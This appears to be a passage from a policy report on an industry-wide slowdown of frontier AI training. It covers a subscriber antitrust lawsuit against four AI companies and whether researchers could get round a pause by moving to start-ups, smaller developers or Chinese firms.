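Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on September 12. They also cite the July statement as an earlier stage of the alleged coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

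According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. To win, they will have to prove that the companies reached an agreement. The companies' public support for the same idea is weaker evidence than a deal on which training runs to delay. Anthropic said it had decided on its delay independently.

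The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate its part of the case from the other defendants' and move it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that a judge had refused to allow the separation. That decision doesn't settle whether there was an illegal agreement.

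The suit already gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing a joint slowdown, even in public. It may also make employees more nervous about signing joint statements. Employees are not defendants, but the plaintiffs' evidence against the companies includes a text that many employees signed for safety reasons.

### Start-ups, smaller developers and China

Even if the four defendants and Meta all slowed down lawfully, researchers who disliked this could found a company or join a smaller one. Rules that apply only to the largest models would leave such companies free to continue, and a founder's shares could be worth more to her than anything in the calculation. But most start-ups don't have the chips for a frontier training run, so they could not use everything a researcher knows. They would benefit more from methods that make small models better, and those methods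 could still undermine the slowdown if they also worked at large scale.

A smaller developer with plenty of money and chips is a greater danger. If it is six months behind, as Bellamy estimated for his institute, hiring a few experienced researchers might help it catch up during a pause of similar length. After that it could offer recruits frontier work.

Companies in China are the hardest to include. The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie China described in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. On these figures, a slowdown that covered every American employer would reach about a third of the world's top researchers, and adding every employer in China would raise that to about three-quarters.

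Carnegie attributed the change to more Chinese researchers staying in China, so the change is not evidence that staff at American companies are leaving for China. Studies like this usually identify top researchers by their published papers. If this one did, it may have missed people at frontier companies, who often publish little.

Most American researchers would find such a move very hard. If the expense, disruption and time away from her family involved in moving to China were as bad for the researcher in the example as losing $1.0 million, the same $2.2 million offer would be worth $1.2 million to her and she would stay. A colleague who grew up in Beijing and has parents there might find the move easier than changing jobs within California. A company planning a long pause would have particular reason to find good substitute work for such researchers and to help them keep their visas.

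A long American pause could also end the country's lead over China even if every researcher stayed. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He wrote that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models. In response to Amodei's plan, the state newspaper China Daily wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".
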